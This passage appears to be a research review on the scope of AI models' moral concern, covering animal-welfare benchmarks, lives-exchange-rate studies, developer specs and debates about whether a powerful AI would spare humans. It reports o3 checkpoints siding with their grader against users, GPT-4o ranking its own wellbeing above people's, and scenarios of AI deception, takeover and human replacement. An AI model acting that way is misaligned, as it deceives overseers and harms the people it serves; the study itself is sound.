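*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the formula on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers tracked features of the model's internal activity and trained only later layers, so any change in the average had to come from selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature became more or less common, but not reliably with the size of the change.

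Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, because each narrower strategy has fewer chances to earn reward. For example, in 1,000 rounds of one game, a trick that works only in that game can earn reward 1,000 times. If the rounds are divided evenly among 100 games, each game's trick can earn reward only 10 times, while a strategy that works in every game can still earn it 1,000 times.

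One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare. Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader when they believed it wanted something different from users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

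Concern for others would also earn rewards in many training environments if their graders rewarded kindness. Training in varied environments should therefore help it compete with narrow habits, such as being polite only in medical conversations. But variety can't separate caring about people from pleasing the grader when both earn the same rewards, as in the example of the robot and the secret reward button.

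### Broad traits and narrow concern

A trait can spread to every topic a model handles without benefiting anyone new. Suppose a model learns to give its user's welfare a weight of α = 0.5 and a chicken's a weight of γ = 0. If these values spread from medical advice to menus, farm design and law, the model becomes more consistent both in helping the user and in neglecting the chicken.

Most of the tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues concern deception, cheating, safety and health. One of their 15 traits is whether a model's standards would still look fair "if identities, affiliations, or favored parties were swapped", which bears on parochialism among people. The trained model's score for this trait rose from 0.53 to 0.76. None of the traits mentions animals. Researchers have to vary who stands to gain or lose to find out whose interests a model gives weight to.

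### What models say about animals

Models can pick up attitudes to animals from ordinary text. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) examined an older kind of language software trained on news, Wikipedia and Twitter. It measured how closely the software associated positive adjectives with humans, farmed animals and other animals, and found a bias between species. AnimalHarmBench, which Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models' whole answers to more than 4,000 questions. Other models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. Results varied considerably between models and between kinds of animal.

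*Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to classify statements that discriminate against animals of 44 species and to say whether the statements were morally wrong. Models usually recognised the discrimination but rarely condemned it. They also chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. But when a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for the human. Adults in the study of magical snow strongly preferred the person even then, so these models may have been responding to intelligence more than to species.

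### What models do to animals

A model gives up nothing by answering a question about animals, and its answer doesn't affect any animal. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book an outing for a customer who never mentioned animal welfare. On average, 65% of the available options didn't involve exploiting animals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, chose one of these 64.7% of the time, and the worst two did so 19% of the time.

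The comparison with random choice may overstate the models' indifference, because the researchers designed the harmful option to match the customer's request best. The differences in how the models treated similar activities are more informative. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they were more likely to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention (ρ = 0.58, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). They may have learned which kinds of cruelty people object to rather than a general concern for animals.

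Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, put a price on sparing an animal. Nine models directed tractors that were gathering corn. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it for free or go around it, usually for 2 of its roughly 200 units of fuel. All nine avoided at least 99% of rocks, which damage a tractor, so they understood the choice. In one version, the instructions said that the team's score included whether the model behaved as a moral agent, without defining what that meant. The table shows how often five of the models drove over the animal:

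| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

No fixed value of γ can explain such a large change. Most of these models behaved more like the inattentive factory owner, who would have stopped if he had thought about the people downstream. When the instructions mentioned morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature that a moral agent would avoid harming, but without that line it called the pig an obstacle that the tractor could flatten without penalty. Some models drove over animals even when there was no penalty for going around them, which also suggests inattention, since a model that gave the animals any weight would have avoided them.

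But the instructions also made morality part of the score, so the models may have been trying to score well. When the researchers told two Claude models that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. The models' reasoning can't show whether the instruction reminded them of something they valued or they just learned from it what would earn points.

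The moral instruction was also easy to weaken. Adding four short points about how the tractor works raised the share of animals that the models drove over, from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. With the added points, Gemini cited the rule about flattening things far more often than it cited morality, so the points seem to have led it to treat the task as operating a machine.

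All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models spared farm animals partly because the animals are worth money. In *Speciesism in AI*, by contrast, models defended harm to farmed animals more readily than harm to other animals. Both results could follow from treating animals according to their use to people, since a pig is treated as a meal in a conversation about food and as somebody's property on a farm.

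Results on one test can also predict results on another poorly. Of the four models given both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how models value people. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and then estimated a value for each outcome. They modelled the value of saving N people from a given country as

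U = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the model is indifferent between N₁ people from the first and N₂ from the second when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of some humans. GPT-4o comes from an American company, so its ranking of countries differs from the usual human pattern of favouring one's own.

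These rates are easy to overinterpret. If b is 0.5 higher for the second country, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 when a = 1, but about 12 to 1 when a = 0.2. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people will therefore seem to value some people far more than others, even if its preference between them is slight. Forcing a choice can have a similar effect, because even a tiny preference then decides the answer, as it could for Chen's agents when giving was free.

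Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the method in 2025, in a wider study of how unstable models' survey answers are. They found that the unequal valuations depended heavily on forcing a choice, and that GPT-4o mostly treated the lives as equal when it was allowed to say so. The original results may still matter if a model is ever forced to choose, but they are weak evidence that it has a settled ranking of nationalities. They also don't show what it would do if its choice had consequences, and the tractor test suggests that small changes in its instructions could matter more.

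### Compassion trained on animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether concern itself spreads from one kind of being to another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a few thousand invented documents that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible and never mentioned humans. They trained a second model on documents about urban density, a politically similar topic. The first model showed more compassion for humans than the second on a 15-question test (p = 0.007), and the difference remained after further training on unrelated tasks (p = 0.009).

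This is encouraging, but the documents often used phrases such as "sentient beings", which include humans. The model may have learned a general idea that already covered people rather than extending a lesson about animals. Its earlier training also included a lot of text about compassion for humans, so the new documents may have strengthened what it had already learned. A harder test would be to train a model on compassion for people and then measure how it treats animals, because human concern usually weakens as it extends to more distant groups.

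Unrelated training can also quickly erase much of what a model has learned about whom to care for. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents scored 76.8% on a test of concern for animals, while one trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary training, the first model's score fell to 47.9% and the second's was 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, both scored about 52%. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

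### What developers write down

Developers also state whose interests should count. Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should care about people other than those it works for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. When a request could cause harm, Claude should also weigh the welfare of "non-human moral patients", meaning those whose interests matter morally. The phrase does not specify which animals qualify or how much weight their welfare should get.

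OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, from 2024, asked models to consider "a broad range of stakeholders, including content creators and the general public". A passage added in 2025 calls "human safety and human rights" paramount to the company's mission. Neither passage mentions animals.

Writing a value down doesn't ensure that a model will act on it unprompted. Claude Opus 4.8 came out after Anthropic had published a commitment to non-human welfare, but when acting as a travel agent, it chose harmless outings no more often than chance. When its instructions said it worked for a company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, it chose harmless outings 94% of the time.

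## What narrow human concern implies for advanced AI

A travel agent that ignores dolphins is no danger to its customers. But people may one day depend on the goodwill of AI systems far more capable than themselves, much as dolphins now depend on people. A pessimist can argue from human kindness that this would go badly:

1. Human kindness comes from innate reward combined with learning.
2. It is narrow by default, so people care most about those close to them and much less about everyone else.
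3. AI systems that learn from reward will resemble people in this respect.
4. Humans may therefore fall outside a powerful AI's concern, or get very little weight in it.

Some objections to this argument imply a worse outlook. For instance, if AI systems do not resemble people at all, they may care about nobody.

### Would an AI be kind at all?

Most researchers in this debate accept that human kindness comes from innate reward combined with learning, but they disagree about how specialised the reward must be. Beren Millidge argues that empathy arises because brains use the same concepts for themselves and others, which would mean an AI system could acquire some empathy without anyone planning it. Steven Byrnes argues that empathy lasts only where an innate drive keeps rewarding it. In that case, a system without such a drive would lose any empathy it started with.

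Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that niceness is unnatural, meaning that a mind could learn to cooperate without it. Caring about others helped our ancestors form alliances, but a mind could get the same benefit by building a reputation for honesty or letting potential allies inspect its reasoning. Human empathy may also depend on people understanding others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. An AI system might work differently and have nothing that corresponds to pain.

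Soares added that a mind with some niceness might lose it by reflecting on its own motives. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. It could remove the inconsistency by caring about everybody or by caring about nobody.

A reviewer of many essays on shard theory replied that human evolution matters here only through the brains it produced. If empathy depends on a particular design, engineers can try to copy that design without repeating the history behind it. The reviewer also expected an AI that already endorsed its altruism to avoid changes that would destroy that altruism. This is a good reason to think a kind AI is possible, but a weaker reason to expect one by default, because someone would first have to find the right design and make sure that the AI came to endorse its altruism.

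### Is narrowness learned or inherited?

The evidence that human kindness is narrow by default is mixed. People favour insiders, but the average bias is small, and about half of the measurements by Böhm and colleagues were universalist. In the toy calculation of the child who meets outsiders, the same way of learning produced either a universalist or a hostile person, depending on what was rewarded, so learning from reward doesn't have to make concern narrow.

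Natural selection may explain more of the narrowness, by favouring help for relatives and perhaps hostility towards other groups in war. An AI system has no relatives and no ancestors who fought wars, so it lacks both reasons to be parochial.

An AI without an evolutionary history like ours has less reason to be narrow in its concern, but it also has less reason to be kind. Selection for helping relatives and returning favours is also a leading explanation of why people are kind at all. An AI shares no genes with humans, and one that could easily overpower them would not need their favours. How kind or narrow it turns out to be depends on its training.

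### Whom training treats as insiders

Children are first rewarded for kindness by a few familiar people, while chatbots are rewarded for helping users of every nationality. If a chatbot's kindness stays close to the cases it learned from, its in-group may be humans in general. The tests of language models partly fit this idea. Agents that favoured their own group against other AI agents divided points about evenly with humans, while many models neglected animals unless their instructions mentioned morality or animal welfare.

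Training may not give AI models broad moral concern. A model may learn to please its graders rather than to care about people. Models also learn from human writing, much of which is parochial. And as AI agents spend more of their training working with one another, they could come to treat other agents as familiar partners and humans as outsiders.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, describes a more hopeful difference between AI training and evolution. He points out that evolution couldn't make people want to maximise their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. Language models learn what honesty and harm mean early in training, so later training can build motives out of those concepts. A model needs some understanding of honesty to value it, though that understanding doesn't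 guarantee that it will.

Carlsmith also objects to counting every alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring all the times models behave well in new situations. He still expects AI systems built with current methods to have rather strange motives.

### How much kindness would be enough?

Even a very small concern for humans might be enough for an AI to keep them alive. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human judgements, argued this in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He was disputing the idea that a powerful AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all just to use their atoms. He still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

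Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what existing weak creatures want. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this, which is plausible. A millionth of the world's annual output is about $110 million, and the ASPCA, a single American animal charity, spends more than that. As Christiano understood them, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He thought they were overconfident, because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would spend at least a million times that share.

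The fraction of its resources that an AI spends on humans could decide whether anyone survives. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. An AI that captured all of the sun's energy and spent a billionth of it on humans could give them about twice what Earth gets now. A trillionth would provide only 0.2% of what Earth gets now.

However, an AI that gives humans a small weight won't necessarily give them a small share. Suppose it divides its resources into a share x for its own projects and a share h for humans, and gives humans a weight of γ relative to its projects. Here are two ways it might value the result:

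| What the AI maximises | Best share for humans | If γ is one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| ln(x) + γ ln(h) | γ / (1 + γ) | About one millionth |
| x + γh | 0 whenever γ is below 1 | Nothing |

The first AI values each extra galaxy less than the one before, so it eventually prefers to use a small share of its resources for humans. The second always prefers to put more resources into its own projects. Christiano's estimate is reassuring only if a powerful AI resembles the first, or has many separate motives that each control some of its resources.

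### Caring in the right way

Soares accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving weak creatures what they want, in precisely the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that humans have this kind of kindness. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thought that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would try to improve it rather than simply grant its wishes.

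An AI might likewise want to improve humans by its own standards, or grant their wishes in a way that ruined them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that grants every human wish within a fixed energy budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. Another decides that all animals count nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones. A third preserves humans after editing them to suit its tastes, as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples, which they don't offer as predictions, to show that an AI could care slightly about humans in many ways, few of which would turn out well for humans.

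Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes a safeguard. When people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they try something else. An AI that consulted humans would learn that they didn't want to die, and could act on that without a theory of their ideal wishes. Soares answered that people might agree to every step of a process and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved him towards thinking that an AI with more or less random values might keep people alive but distort them. He put the chance of this at at least 1 in 1,000.

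Christiano's safeguard would prevent the crudest disasters, and a language model could easily carry it out. But an AI will consult people only if it already cares about what they want, so the safeguard can't be the reason it starts to care.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that such concern would survive long reflection in humans or AI systems. He argued that people today disregard the wishes of ancient gods because they no longer think in terms that make those wishes matter, not because they have become crueller. A wiser mind might similarly come to regard "existing weak creatures" as a confused category. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found it implausible that most people would, after reflection, want to kill humans who wished to live. The comparison with gods is also weak, because an AI would have no reason to doubt that humans exist.

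### What the human example is worth

According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky replied to him that human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. For example, people needed to trade favours, lived near their allies, used empathy to understand one another and were not clever enough to calculate exactly whom they would benefit from helping. Aliens might have a 5% chance of becoming kind in a similar way, and AI systems might have almost no chance.

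Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If many things can make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some of them too. AI systems also imitate people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for being kind to humans.

The disagreement is about how many favourable conditions kindness requires. Suppose that ten independent conditions favour kindness and that another mind has an even chance of meeting each one. If kindness requires all ten, only 1 such mind in 1,024 will be kind. If any five are enough, about 62% will be. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so it is hard to defend either a near-zero probability of kindness or a confident expectation of it.

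Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Natural selection shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and people then became powerful too quickly for selection to remove whatever kindness was no longer useful. But developers continue to train AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness reduces a system's reward during that training, the system may learn exactly when to stop being kind. Christiano noted that this depends on what developers reward. Training could preserve kindness if it did not reduce reward, but would eventually remove it if kindness were often a serious disadvantage.

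Competition could have a similar effect after training. If AI systems design their successors and compete for resources, those that use any resources on humans may slowly lose to those that don't. A patient AI with a small concern for humans might avoid this by doing whatever competition required and helping them later, but only while keeping humans alive takes few resources. If rival systems heated the planet by building as much industry as possible, protecting people could take far more than a billionth of anyone's resources.

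The history of animals supports both sides. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds to the objection that horses survived after engines replaced them. He says that they survived because some people like horses, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI like humans in that way. Despite that affection, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. A small amount of concern protects the weak only when nobody gains much by harming them. People now spend billions of dollars a year on helping animals, but they also kill tens of billions of them for food. Christiano acknowledged that people kill cows when it serves some other goal.

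### Safety without the right kind of caring

This matters most if a powerful AI has long-term goals of its own and freely reshapes the world to achieve them. Carlsmith accepts that even slightly wrong goals could be disastrous in such a system, so he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely rather than for an ideal ruler. The most important motives are then refusals to do things such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

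Such refusals leave more room for error than goals do. Carlsmith compares them to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Even if an AI had odd reasons for refusing to seize power, people would be safe as long as it refused every time it had the chance.

An AI with γ = 0 for humans, in the earlier notation, could still be safe if it never considered killing them an option. But Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that none of its refusals covers. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives. His argument makes safety depend less on the exact scope of an AI's concern, but it requires the refusals to hold in situations nobody could test.

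### Concern that is too narrow or too wide

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, with a reward function its programmers write. He wants the AI to care, but worries that its concern could be so narrow that it cares no more about people than people care about bacteria, or so wide that it spends resources that could have gone to people on the supposed welfare of teddy bears.

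Charismatic animals seem to trigger people's social drives, as human faces and voices do. Programmers could choose what triggers similar drives in an AI. Byrnes's instinct is to make the AI care specifically about people, and to rely on people's wishes to ensure that animals are treated well. He notes that people generally want this when it costs them nothing. But treating farm animals well costs a good deal, so this plan might not improve the treatment of most of them.

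An AI can also care about the right beings in the wrong way. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would make an AI want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, so it might strap them to tables and give them heroin, or replace them with something that could feel more pleasure. He hopes that a desire for approval would counteract this by making the AI respect people's preferences and take pride in behaving well.

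### Whether kindness survives great power

Wanting approval may restrain people mainly because they can't be sure of escaping blame. Byrnes is unusually careful not to lie, and when he is tempted to, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI might know that nobody could catch it. It might also alter people's brains to make them admire it, instead of earning their admiration.

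Suppose an AI would gain 2 units of utility from a lie, but would lose 20 from shame if caught, which happens with probability q. The expected value of lying is then 2 − 20q. If q is 0.2, the AI expects to lose 2 by lying and stays honest, but if q falls to 0.01, it expects to gain 1.8. Now suppose it would also lose 3 from hurt pride if it lied, even if nobody found out. It then stays honest even when q is 0, because 2 − 3 = −1.

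Byrnes thinks people have pride of this second kind. They can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes himself doesn't mind annoying people when he is confident he is right, but he hates being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't care. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, remained fairly sane and humble. This is weak evidence, since Lee never had absolute power and many other rulers became worse as they gained more power.

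Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive great power, but only if they develop in the right way. He describes two ways a man might become proud of knowing about wine. In one, his friends admire wine experts and he wants their admiration. In the other, he loves wine, so he admires people who know about it and is proud to become like them. Byrnes thinks the second is more promising for AI. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might become proud of telling the truth. One that only wanted a particular person's approval would more easily learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns that approval.

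He admits that the mechanism is still hazy and that the plan looks convoluted. The plan also aims more at honesty than at kindness, and an AI could be scrupulously honest with people while giving their welfare no weight.

Even robust pride might not restrain sympathy forever. An AI that respected social norms but wanted everyone to feel blissful could slowly change the norms until people accepted a life of drugged pleasure. Byrnes hopes the AI would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He also reasons that sympathy would do nothing if it were very weak and overwhelm everything else if it were very strong, so some strength in between should work. But there might be no useful range in between, and Byrnes acknowledges that his argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right strength.

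### Whose interests should count

Developers who could choose the scope of an AI's concern would still have to decide how wide to make it. The table shows what three kinds of AI would do if each considered only the total welfare of those it cared about:

| Whose welfare the AI counts | A user wants to cheat a stranger | People want cheap chicken | AI minds would benefit more than people from the same resources |
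|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | Helps | Helps if the user benefits | Favours the user |
| All humans' equally | Refuses if the stranger would lose more than the user gains | Helps | Favours humans |
| All feeling beings' equally | Refuses if the stranger would lose more than the user gains | Refuses if the chickens lose more than people gain | Favours the AI minds |

An AI loyal only to its user would be parochial in the user's favor and would increase the user's power to harm outsiders. That might matter little when the user is booking a holiday, but a great deal when the user is a dictator. An AI concerned for all humans would avoid this problem, but it would give no weight to animals or to any AI systems that can suffer, except where people happened to care about them.

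Impartial concern has the opposite danger. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that it could lead to replacing humanity. If AI systems can feel, and can get more pleasure than people from the same energy, then anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should give the energy to them. The essay quotes researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. This is one man's estimate, and it is weak evidence of how such people would act.

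The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise in which AI minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If AI minds get 100 times as much wellbeing from each unit, the compromise produces only about 0.01% less total wellbeing than giving AI everything, and a ten-thousandth of a galaxy is far more than people have now. AI Frontiers replies that nobody can control the future so precisely. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing might have to choose between a guarantee for humans and a larger future for AI, and would probably choose the larger future for AI.

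That is a serious risk, but it doesn't show that impartiality is mistaken. As one critic of the essay pointed out, slave owners wouldn't have liked the conclusions of impartial reasoning either. AI Frontiers prefers Eigenism, a theory in which each individual's care for others depends on how closely they are connected. This resembles the curve for social distance, but as a recommendation rather than a description of people. It would justify a parent's love, but critics worry that it would also justify favouring one's own nation or race. It also seems an odd theory to give an AI, which might reasonably conclude that it is more closely connected to other AI systems than to humans.

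Yudkowsky and Soares share the impartial ideal but draw a different conclusion from it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about all kinds of minds, including those that run on transistors. But they expect that a superintelligence built hastily would not, and would prevent other civilisations from existing. It might not even be conscious, in which case nobody would benefit from humanity's replacement. They compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, since people who want a future full of different kinds of minds can't hand it to one that would tolerate no others. If they are right about what such an AI would want, even someone who gives humans no special weight should oppose building it soon.

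An AI could also give weight to everyone's welfare without having the authority to act on its conclusions. It might tell people that their chicken farms cause great suffering and refuse to design a crueller one, but leave existing farms alone unless people voted to close them. This would protect humans from an AI that thought their resources would do more good elsewhere, but it would also let the chickens' suffering continue until people voted to end it.

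Whoever chooses the scope of an AI's moral concern must also decide whether the AI may later revise it. Byrnes finds both answers unacceptable. If the AI's values can change, nobody can predict whom it will care about after it has learned things that people don't know. If its values can't change, it will preserve today's mistakes. An AI with the fixed values of a typical European government in 1750 would have gone on defending the slave trade. Carlsmith's instruction-following AI would leave the decision to people, who could widen their moral circle or narrow it again.
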